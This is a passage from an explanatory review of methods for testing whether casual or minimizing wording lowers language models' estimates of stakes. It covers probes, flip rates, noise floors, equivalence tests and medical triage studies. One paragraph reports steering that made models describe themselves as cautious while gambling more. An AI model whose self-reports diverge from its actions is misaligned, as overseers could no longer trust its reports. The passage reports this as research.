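GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training messages in pairs. In one pair, an anxious writer asks how a coastal town can stop a chemical plant from dumping waste, and a second writer asks how to revive students' interest in a compost project. The messages used four tones (casual, overly polite, angry and vulnerable) and four languages. McKenzie and colleagues dropped messages that GPT-4o scored from 4 to 7 out of 10 for stakes, and those that relied most on telltale words such as "minor".

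They tested the probe on six other datasets: medical reports, doctor–patient conversations, social media posts about mental health, two collections involving harmful requests, and conversations in which an AI uses software tools. GPT-4o labeled these too. In a sample, human reviewers agreed with its high-stakes or low-stakes labels 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time.

The main measure was AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random high-stakes text above a random low-stakes one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe averaged 0.916. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.929 when asked directly whether each text was high-stakes, although another table in the same paper lists its score as 0.970. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes texts and the best language model caught 55%. But the probe needs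 only about a millionth as much computation, because it reuses activations the model has already produced.

The test sets also leave out texts with middling scores, which are the most likely to change category when reworded.

### Does the probe follow words or context?

Some of McKenzie and colleagues' results suggest the probe uses context. A classifier based on word frequencies did much worse than the probe on the six test sets. Probes trained on messages in one tone also stayed accurate on messages in other tones, including casual ones. But this doesn't show that tone has no effect, because a casual message could score lower than a neutral message about the same event and still fall on the correct side of the threshold.

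The researchers' handwritten examples show that a single word can change whether the probe flags a message as high-stakes. The probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when they removed "emergency". Humor and mild phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a dangerous message.

Research on probes for harmful requests raises similar doubts. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that classifiers based on short sequences of words did about as well as probes. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes in five open models on broad sets of harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on 70 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, on the same topic. One request might be to deploy malware and the other to analyze it during an authorized investigation. The probes' AUROC fell from at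 least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860. At their original thresholds, the probes flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in these pairs.

Two word-based classifiers fell further than the probes, to 0.535 and 0.567, so the probes had learned something beyond vocabulary. New classifiers trained on the activations for the matched pairs reached at least 0.980, but word-based classifiers trained on the same pairs reached about 0.95. A classifier can therefore tell even carefully matched requests apart by their wording alone.

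### A reframing test for a stakes probe

Nobody seems to have published a test of a stakes probe on matched rewordings of the same events. Such a test could use the same fact lists and controls as a rating test, as long as the story stops before the outcome is known. For example, a user could write that three people have just breathed in chlorine gas and ask whether they should go home.

The tester would record the probe's score for the neutral, paraphrased, casual, hypothetical and euphemistic versions. As a control, the tester could change the meaning by replacing the chlorine gas with steam from the showers, which should lower the score sharply in every style. Comparing the totals before applying σ is better, because σ shrinks changes in extreme cases.

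The tester would also ask the same model to rate each message. Suppose both measures respond properly to the steam. The casual version could then give these results:

| Model's rating | Probe's score | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Tone affects neither |
| Falls | Steady | The activations still show the danger, but tone affects the answer |
| Steady | Falls | The probe reacts to words that don't affect the answer |
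| Falls | Falls | The wording changed the model's estimate, or tone affects the rating and the probe separately |

Running a word-frequency classifier on the same messages would help interpret a fall in the probe's score. Another check is a keyword holdout, in which the test texts don't contain telltale words from the training texts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word-based classifiers performed substantially worse on this kind of test.

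### Cue words in internal features

A component that becomes active whenever a prompt is about morality may be responding to the word "morally". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tested this in 14 open models with 227 pairs of short phrases, which five people checked. The phrases in each pair differ by only a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differ morally, some by another standard such as manners or prudence, and some only in how good a thing or situation is. The models completed each phrase with and without the word "morally".

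Liga and colleagues examined features, which are recurring patterns that a separate program finds in a model's activations. They selected features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones, but most of these responded much more to the word "morally" than to what the prompt was about.

The results were different for attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. In each model, the ten heads that most affected moral answers were just as important for judgments about manners or prudence when the prompt included "morally", and nearly as important when it didn't. Without that word, they were also as important for phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person. So these heads respond to content, but not specifically to moral content. In 400 scenarios from another source, removing them also reduced the difference between the models' judgments of acceptable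 and unacceptable behavior by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

The design would work for testing a stakes probe, though none of this measures severity. A tester could describe the same danger with and without the word "emergency", and also use the word in harmless messages.

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a prompt's surface vocabulary may determine which features are most active and so shape the answer. The evidence is exploratory and comes from one response to each of 54 prompts in one model. Some highly active neurons had automatically generated descriptions that matched a prompt's setting, such as the switching mechanism in a trolley problem. But the researchers didn't alter any neurons to test whether they affected the verdict, and neurons that respond to levers would be active in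 a story about a lever either way.

### When is an estimate implicit?

Calling an estimate "implicit" suggests that the model forms it without being asked and that it influences what the model does. A stakes probe offers some support for the first claim, since it works on ordinary conversations where nobody asked about stakes. But a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so it doesn't establish the second.

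*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe separated hazardous from harmless medical cases in Qwen 2.5 7B with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's written answers detected only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, while the 45.1% also depends on how readily the model labels a case hazardous. A fairer comparison would use the probe's detection rate at the same false-alarm rate as the model's answers.

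Researchers can show that a model uses some internal information by changing that information and seeing what happens. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this for risk-taking in four open models. They added patterns to the models' activations, then had the models answer questionnaires about themselves and complete two gambling tasks. Patterns based on descriptions of risk-taking people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but did not change the gambling in any of 40. Patterns based on the models' own past choices changed the gambling in all 16 tests and had little effect on the questionnaires. By combining patterns, the researchers could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it gambled more.

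That study concerns willingness to take risks, not estimates of harm, but it shows why a tester who changes the activations that a stakes probe reads should check the model's advice and actions as well as its ratings. If all three change in the expected direction, the tester will have a good case for calling what the probe reads an implicit estimate. For now, it is safer to call it information about stakes.

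Behavior gives more direct evidence about what influences a model's actions, but an implicit estimate of the stakes is only one possible explanation for it. For example, a health tool that describes a danger and still advises waiting may have underestimated the danger or failed to act on a correct estimate. Sun and colleagues' method can help separate these explanations, but it uses stated estimates.

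## How do you tell a real shift from noise?

A language model may give different answers to the same question. If it rates the neutral version of an accident 62 out of 100 and the casual version 58, the casual tone may have lowered the rating, or the difference may be random variation. A tester has to measure how much the ratings differ between the two versions, how much they vary when the tone stays the same, and how uncertain both measurements are.

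### Four measures of a shift

In this invented example, two models rate five accidents from 0 to 100, and a rating of 50 or more counts as "serious". Their ratings agree on the neutral versions but not on the casual ones.

| Accident | Neutral (both models) | Casual, model A | Casual, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprained ankle | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Broken wrist | 46 | 36 | 56 |
| Chlorine leak | 54 | 44 | 44 |
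| Severe burn | 58 | 48 | 58 |
| Death of a worker | 95 | 85 | 95 |

There are four common ways to summarize results like these:

- **Flip rate:** the share of events whose category changes, here between "serious" and "not serious".
- **Signed shift:** the average of the casual rating minus the neutral rating, keeping the plus or minus sign.
- **Rank correlation:** how well the events keep their order, where 1 means the order is identical. With n events, and d as the change in an event's rank, it is 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)).
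- **Shares of variance:** how much of the variation in all the ratings comes from differences between events, how much from a framing effect that is the same for every event, and how much is left over. The remainder includes random noise and events that react differently to the framing.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 40% | 40% |
| Signed shift | −10 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 1.0 | 0.9 |
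| Variance due to events | 96% | 98% |
| Variance due to framing | 4% | 0% |
| Remaining variance | 0% | 2% |

Model A's ratings fell for everything, even a death, but its rank correlation is perfect because the order stayed the same. The two models have the same flip rate, although both of A's flips went from "serious" to "not serious" and B's went in opposite directions. B's signed shift is zero because its one rise cancels its one fall. If a third model lowered every rating by 3 points, its flip rate would be zero, since none of the ratings for these accidents would cross the line at 50.

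The variance shares make model A look steadier than it is. The accidents range from a sprained ankle to a death, so differences between them account for far more of the variance than a ten-point drop does. With five moderately serious accidents, the same drop would account for a much larger share. Variance shares help find the main source of variation within one test, but they are a poor way to compare tests that use different events.

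Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, found that models can rank people well even when their ratings are shifted up or down. Eleven open models, with various instructions and scoring methods, estimated depression symptoms from 189 interviews. In their typical set-ups, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked the participants about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80. But out of 100 people, Qwen would flag 24 as likely to be depressed and Mistral would flag 80. Lin compares a model with shifted ratings to "a bathroom scale with a misplaced zero". The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in symptom scores, while stable differences between the participants explained 10.5%. These shifts came from changing the model, but a rank correlation would also fail to detect the effect of a joking tone that lowered every rating.

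A flip rate alone could reflect random variation, so it helps to report the direction of the changes too. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), seven models gave advice after reading the same probabilities worded as gains or as losses. The recommendation changed in 32.4% of 6,644 cases. At least 92% of the changes went in the same direction, from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no" under the loss wording. The models' risk ratings also rose by an average of 0.285 points.

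### The noise floor

The noise floor is how much a model's answers vary when a tester repeats the identical question. These accidental rises and falls tend to cancel out in a signed shift, but they add up in a flip rate. A flip rate of 8% therefore means little until the tester knows how many answers flip when nothing has changed.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured one in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Four models, all from 2024 or early 2025, chose between five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there isn't enough information. Each model judged every original three times, and its most common verdict became the reference. The models then judged edited versions 129,156 times. A verdict that differed from the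 reference counted as a flip.

Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather. Viewpoint edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang. Persuasion edits added a remark such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The noise floor is the share of dilemmas on which a model's three verdicts on the unedited version weren't all the same.

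| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Change of viewpoint | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the flips after surface edits are largely within the noise floor and that those after a change of viewpoint clearly exceed it. The conclusion about surface edits is doubtful. GPT-4.1's 7.3% is well above its own floor of 3.9%, and the published floors are too high for this comparison, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one. Suppose a model has two possible verdicts on a dilemma and gives the less common one with probability q. Then:

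P(three runs aren't unanimous) = 3q(1 − q)

For small q, the published floor is about 3q, while a single new run differs from the reference with a probability of only about q. The gap is narrower for larger q, but a like-for-like floor would still be between one-third and two-thirds of the published one. For GPT-4.1, the like-for-like floor would be 1.3% to 2.6%. Verdicts differ after surface edits more often than this floor in every model except perhaps DeepSeek V3, so the edits probably did change some verdicts.

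The 24.3% for viewpoint is far above any of these floors, but changes in the question's wording may explain some of it. The models received a differently worded question for each viewpoint, with plain labels such as "Main_At_Fault" in place of the forum's abbreviations.

How much a model's verdicts vary on the original dilemma also helps to predict whether they will flip after an edit. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had each model judge each of 200 dilemmas 15 times and measured the spread of its verdicts. This spread correlated with the flip rate after edits at between 0.23 and 0.49, depending on the model. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71.) Running the original several times therefore helps to identify the close cases that a test needs.

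A model can have a noise floor of zero when the same prompt is repeated and still be sensitive to wording. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulates a judge that always gives the same score to the same prompt but changes its scores when the instructions are phrased differently. A paraphrase control would reveal this sensitivity, which repeats would never show. *Framing Matters* (2026) uses the flip rate between paraphrases as its baseline for this reason.

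The noise floor also depends on how much the paraphrases reword the prompt. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models received two conflicting instructions of equal authority. Presenting the instructions in different ways shifted the mix of answers by 0.244 to 0.339 on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap), compared with 0.023 to 0.075 for paraphrases. But the paraphrases changed only the phrase connecting the two instructions, so a more thorough rewording might have raised the noise floor.

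*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against trying to remove the noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, to zero. A model that normally outputs "serious" 60% of the time would then output it every time. A joke that lowered the 60% to 45% would look like a complete reversal, while one that lowered it to 55% would seem to have no effect.

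### Agreement between answer formats

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed how the models had to answer. In the main study, the models gave a verdict and then an explanation. In other formats, they gave the explanation first, received the same instructions in the system message (the part of a prompt that usually carries a developer's instructions), or received only the dilemma and responded freely. On 100 unedited dilemmas, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of the verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%.

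In the larger sample of 1,200 texts, the formats with fixed verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.55:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva included the free responses, only 35.7% of verdicts matched across all three alternative formats. Some of those mismatches are probably classification errors, because the model that sorted the free responses into verdicts agreed with human raters on only about half of a small sample.

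The 67.6% probably understates agreement on typical dilemmas. The sample contained equal numbers of four verdicts, so verdicts against the other party made up only a quarter of it, compared with over half of the full dataset. Those verdicts flipped 8.9% of the time after edits to the story, while verdicts that no one was at fault flipped 54.0% of the time.

Even so, the disagreement limits what a test with a single format can show. If a third of the verdicts might have been different with the explanation first, "the model blames the narrator" can only be claimed for the format tested. A difference between two wordings may carry over better to other formats, because a format that lowers every rating by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged. The study provides some evidence for this, since the gap between fixed-verdict and free formats was similar for all the kinds of edit. But a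 joke might still shift the ratings more in one format than another, so a tester should measure the shift in at least two.

Another reason to report story edits and format changes separately is that, on balance, they moved verdicts in opposite directions. Among flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame, story edits moved 5,426 verdicts toward blame and 3,283 away from it, while format changes moved 395 toward blame and 1,715 away. A combined flip rate would not show this difference.

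Preferences may depend even more on the format. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, in five question formats. In the balanced analysis of five models, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the format. That figure was below 36.5% in 95% of simulations with no format effect. Models' preferences about their own shutdown may be less stable than their estimates of how bad a burn is, so the share could be much smaller for severity judgments.

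### Count events, not answers

Suppose a test has 40 events, and the model rates each version of each event 24 times. That makes 960 ratings per wording, but only 40 events. If the casual version of the chlorine accident happens to be unusually funny, all 24 of its ratings will reflect that. Treating those ratings as independent evidence is an error that *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls pseudoreplication.

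The solution is to average the repeated ratings first, so that each event has one number per wording, and then take the difference for each event. The standard error, which measures how much the average shift would vary if the tester drew other events of the same kind, is:

standard error = (standard deviation of the event differences) / √(number of events)

Taking differences within events also removes the variation between a sprained ankle and a death, which would otherwise hide a small effect of tone.

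Miller shows why extra repeats soon stop helping. With n questions and K answers to each:

variance of the average = (variance between questions + variance between repeated answers / K) / n

Raising K reduces only the variance between repeated answers to the same question. In one of Miller's examples, where answers are either right or wrong, two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third compared with one, and four reduce it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

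Events can be related to each other too. On a reading test where several questions were about the same passage, the standard error tripled once Miller accounted for this. If a stakes test includes a chlorine leak with three workers and the same leak with thirty, those two events belong in one group. The software library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations.

The choice of prompt and rater adds further uncertainty. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors that ignored these sources were 53% to 70% too small in applications to safety and political ideology. In the safety application, Messing projected that using three prompt wordings and three judge models instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Five wordings and eight repeats would reduce it by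 only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

Repeats are enough if the tester cares only about these 40 events, for example because they are the exact cases a company has to handle. NIST makes a similar distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions and "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of similar questions. A claim that casual wording lowers a model's ratings of accidents is about accidents in general, so its uncertainty estimate has to account for which events were sampled.

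### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show stability

Even if joking lowered ratings by 10 points on average, a test with five events could easily find no statistically significant effect, because five events give an imprecise estimate. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, say that reporting such results as "no difference" is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim only on a non-significant result.

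No test can show that a shift is exactly zero, but equivalence testing can show that it is too small to matter. It works like this:

1. **Choose a margin before seeing the results.** The margin is the largest shift that the tester would consider negligible, such as 5 points in either direction.
2. **Test whether the shift could be −5 or lower.**
3. **Test whether the shift could be +5 or higher.**
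4. **Conclude that the ratings are equivalent only if the data rule out both.**

This procedure is called "two one-sided tests". At the usual 5% error rate, it gives the same answer as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval is inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side.

A test for equivalence and an ordinary test for a difference can together give several results. Here are invented intervals for a margin of ±5:

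| 90% interval for the shift | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −1.5 to 2 | No detectable shift, and any shift is negligible |
| −4 to −1 | A real shift, but a negligible one |
| −7 to 2 | Inconclusive |
| −8.5 to −3.5 | A real shift that may or may not be negligible |
| −10 to −6 | A real shift that is too large to ignore |

The last row uses an extension that Isager describes in *TST Tutorial*, which also tests whether the effect is outside the margin. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) similarly sorts its results as swayed, within the threshold or inconclusive. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option less often under loss wording than under gain wording. The gap was 62 percentage points with no information cards (swayed), 6 points with three cards (inconclusive) and 4 points with four (within the threshold).

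There is no standard margin for ratings of harm. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale because that was about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 percentage points because the differences considered important there were 30 to 48 points, and also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. In a stakes test, the margin could depend on what the ratings are for. If a service sends every message rated 60 or higher to a human reviewer, the tester could work out how many dangerous messages would miss review if ratings dropped by 5 points, and decide whether that is acceptable.

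The tester has to choose the margin in advance, because almost any result fits inside a wide enough one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculated its margins from the data, so it calls them "exclusion bounds". They show which effects the data rule out, but not whether the remaining effects are too small to matter.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model rates 40 events from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most serious. It rates each version 24 times, and the tester averages those ratings. The tester chose a margin of ±5 before starting.

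| Wording | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 62 |
| Paraphrased | 61 |
| Casual | 55 |

The casual versions scored 7 points lower than the neutral ones, and the paraphrases scored 1 point lower. The shift beyond paraphrase is therefore (55 − 62) − (61 − 62) = −6. The neutral rating cancels out, leaving the casual rating minus the paraphrased one. With only one paraphrase per event, an odd paraphrase could distort the result, so it is better to average several.

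For each event, the tester subtracts the paraphrased rating from the casual rating. If the variance of the 40 differences is 90, the standard error of their mean is √(90 / 40) = 1.5.

**The 90% interval.** For 40 events, the interval extends about 1.68 standard errors either way:

−6 ± 1.68 × 1.5 = about −8.5 to −3.5

The interval excludes zero, so casual wording lowered the ratings by more than paraphrasing did. But it includes −5, so the tester can't tell whether the drop is larger than the 5-point margin or small enough to call the model steady. If the average stayed at −6, it would take about 250 events to show that the drop is larger than 5 points.

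Forty events was a reasonable choice. According to a formula from Lakens, 31 events with this much variation would give an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the true shift were zero. But it takes many more events to tell a 6-point drop from a 5-point one.

Treating all 960 pairs of ratings as independent would make the standard error too small. Suppose 81 of the 90 units of variance come from real differences between events, and the other 9 from noise that remains after averaging 24 ratings. The incorrect standard error would be about 0.56, giving an interval of −6.9 to −5.1, and the tester would report with unjustified confidence that the drop is larger than 5 points. Collecting ten times as many ratings of the same events would only reduce the correct standard error from 1.5 to 1.43, while doubling the number of events would reduce it to 1.06.

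Even if the average shift had been inside the margin, individual verdicts could still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. Model B, from the first example, had an average shift of zero although two of its five verdicts flipped. To catch this, the tester can also measure the average size of the change for each event, ignoring its direction, and check whether it is larger for the casual versions than for paraphrases. The tester still needs the meaning-change controls alongside both checks.

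### Comparing the model's shift with people's

Now suppose people rate the same events 3 points lower in the casual versions than in the paraphrases. The model's drop is twice as large, but that doesn't yet show that tone affects the model more than it affects people.

The human figure is also an estimate. If its standard error is 2, the 90% interval for the human shift is about −6.3 to 0.3. The difference between the two shifts is −6 − (−3) = −3. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

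√(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5

The 90% interval for the difference is then about −7.1 to 1.1. It includes zero, so the model may be no more sensitive to joking than people are. If the tester had treated the human shift as exactly −3, the interval would have been about −5.5 to −0.5, and the model would have seemed clearly more sensitive than people.

To show that the model is more sensitive than people, the tester also has to test the difference between the two shifts. It isn't enough that the model's shift is statistically significant and the human one isn't, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"* (2005).

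Human ratings vary with both the people and the events chosen. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* recommends a statistical model that includes both sources of variation when researchers want to generalize to other people and materials. More participants can't make up for too few events. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* explains that brain-imaging studies with few stimuli can overstate effects, even with many participants.

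Using the same events for the human participants and the model can make the comparison more precise. Some casual versions will be funnier than others, and may lower both the human and the model ratings more. If the tester subtracts the human shift from the model's shift for each event, that shared variation cancels out. The uncertainty from the choice of participants remains, and only recruiting more people can reduce it.

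## Do casual or minimizing descriptions lower a model's estimate?

A friend's remark that the symptoms are probably nothing can make a model's medical advice less urgent, at least for some models and some illnesses. There is much less evidence that a casual tone does this by itself. Nearly all the research concerns medical triage, so it measures how urgently a model tells someone to seek care. This urgency is closer to stakes than to severity, because nobody yet knows how the illness will turn out.

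### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days and published the results that February in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests, for a total of 60 case descriptions, or vignettes.

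Each vignette ran under 16 conditions, which combined four either-or choices: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether something made it hard to get care, and whether the message included a remark from family or friends about the symptoms. The tool therefore gave 960 answers. Each time it had to write a short explanation and choose one of four letters:

- **A:** monitor at home
- **B:** see a doctor in the next few weeks
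- **C:** see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- **D:** go to the emergency department now

Three physicians on the research team separately used medical guidelines to decide the right letter for each vignette. They accepted only one letter for half of the vignettes and two neighboring letters for the other half, which were edge cases. For example, a suspected blood clot in the leg could be C or D.

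The best-known result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the physicians did in 33 of 64 answers. All 64 answers came from only two scenarios. An asthma attack accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone with diabetes, accounted for the other five. When the researchers later added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the tool chose D (emergency care) in all 128 answers.

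### What the odds ratio covers

The main result about minimizing remarks is an odds ratio of 11.7. If an event has probability p, then:

odds = p / (1 − p)

odds ratio = odds with the remark / odds without the remark

An odds ratio of 1 means that the remark makes no difference. The supplement to the paper gives separate results for two sets of cases:

| Cases | What the researchers counted | Without the remark | With the remark | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
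|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge cases | Any change from the tool's baseline answer | 8 of 240 (3.3%) | 32 of 240 (13.3%) | 11.69 (3.74 to 36.57) |
| Clear cases needing C or D | Under-triage | 20 of 112 (17.9%) | 15 of 112 (13.4%) | 0.31 (0.07 to 1.30) |

The 11.7 therefore applies only to the edge cases. Changes were four times as common with the remark, not 11.7 times, and the odds ratio calculated directly from the counts is about 4.5.

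The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares answers to the same case. Suppose a remark raises the chance of a change from 30% to 83% in one case out of ten, and the other nine never change. The odds ratio for the one sensitive case is about 11. Averaged over all ten cases, the chance rises from 3% to 8.3%, an odds ratio of about 3.

The direction of the changes is a bigger problem. In their reply to the journal's reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues report that 21 of the 40 changes were toward less urgent care, so the other 19 were toward more urgent care. Only eight changes happened without the remark. Even if all eight were toward more urgent care, at least 11 of the 32 changes with the remark were too. With the remark, the net shift toward less urgent care was therefore at most 10 answers out of 240, and the totals also allow a small net shift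 toward more urgent care. One reviewer described the remarks as a mixture of false reassurance and false alarm, which could explain some of the changes toward more urgent care, but the paper's abstract mentions only minimizing.

So the odds ratio is good evidence that the remarks made the tool's answers flip more often, but it doesn't measure the signed shift, or how far the remarks lowered the urgency of its advice. Nearly all of the changes were between two letters that the physicians accepted, and only 3 of the 480 edge-case answers were less urgent than the lower acceptable letter.

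In the clear cases, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark, but the interval is too wide to rule out a modest effect in either direction. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that edge cases moved because they are uncertain, while the medical signals in clear cases are strong enough to outweigh a bystander's opinion. That is plausible, since judgments of close cases are generally easier to change. But the two rows of the table count different things, so a remark that changed a clear case from C to D would have been counted by the first row's method but not by the second's.

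### Describing the danger and advising waiting

Some of the tool's worst answers mentioned the danger. The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the tool identified the raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, then wrote that the patient could still speak in full sentences and chose C. For the patient with diabetes, it wrote that the results were "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" and again chose C, although even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency.

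Several of these answers came from messages with no minimizing remark, so the remark can't explain them. Ramaswamy and colleagues think the tool judged how the patient was doing at that moment and gave too little weight to how quickly the illness could get worse. If so, it identified the illness but underestimated the stakes. It may instead have estimated the stakes correctly and failed to act on them, as the agents tested by Tang and colleagues sometimes did. The lettered options may also have contributed, because none of them was to see a doctor the same day.

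### The same emergencies in other answer formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of the answer format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, first posted in March 2026 and later expanded. They gave the 60 vignettes, without the minimizing remark, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some messages kept the original wording, and others were rewritten as a patient might type them to a chatbot, with "peeing a lot" in place of "urinating a lot". A physician compared each rewrite with its original, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency.

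The third column covers the same four vignettes as the 52% figure.

| Message | Answer | Emergencies under-triaged | Correct on all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, explanation and confidence score | 17% | 81.8% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% | 80.6% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Free text | 50% | 78.7% |
| Patient-style rewrite | One letter only | 21% | 84.4% |

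The models' free-text answers typically told the patient to get seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a ketone test came back high. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted every free-text answer to a letter, and usually gave this advice a C. When the six models had to answer directly with a letter, they usually chose D. A physician who checked two of the free-text answers agreed that they recommended C and considered C appropriate.

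The effect can also go the other way. On an asthma scenario that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of letter answers but in all free-text answers. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

These results undermine using the 52% figure to estimate how often health chatbots give dangerous advice. They don't show that ChatGPT Health's own answers were right, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test that product. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four vignettes in the version they used, so the fair comparison with their 17% is 25%, which is based on only four answers. Each format also produced new answers, so the advice may have differed as well as its score.

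Before the original study came out, a reviewer raised a similar concern and suggested letting the tool answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that fixed letters made the results reproducible and left less room for interpretation. They added the format to the paper's limitations and confirmed they hadn't tried any other prompts.

### A minimizing remark in two emergencies

The comparison of formats can't confirm or refute the effect of minimizing remarks, because none of its messages contained one. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that did include them. They gave two models all 16 original variants of the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes that listed only symptoms and history. Half of the variants had the remark. The table shows how often each model chose the emergency department:

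| Model | Asthma, no remark | Asthma, with remark | Ketoacidosis, no remark | Ketoacidosis, with remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Opus's drop for ketoacidosis is very unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.001 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts), but the drop for asthma could easily be (p is about 0.3). The variants also differed in race, gender and access to care, but the mix was the same with and without the remark.

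This is stronger evidence of minimization than the odds ratio of 11.7, because the direction is clear and the answers moved away from the only letter that the physicians accepted. It also shows that remarks can affect clear emergencies as well as edge cases. But the evidence is 16 answers from one model about one illness. All 16 used the original letter format, so Opus might have given safer advice in free text.

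### A bystander's opinion or a casual tone

Unlike a casual tone, a friend's remark adds another person's opinion, which may deserve some weight. A friend in the room can see whether the patient is walking and talking normally, which the message may not mention. In a borderline case, that could be a reason to choose C over D. But a friend can't rule out ketoacidosis by looking, so the remark is a poor reason to keep someone with diabetes and typical symptoms away from the emergency department.

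The wording of an opinion can change its effect on a model. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on medical questions fell when the prompt stated outside opinions assertively, and recommends hedged wording. An experiment that adds "my brother is sure it's nothing" therefore introduces both an opinion and the confidence with which it is stated.

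Four versions of a message would separate tone from opinion:

| | No opinion | Friend's opinion |
|---|---|---|
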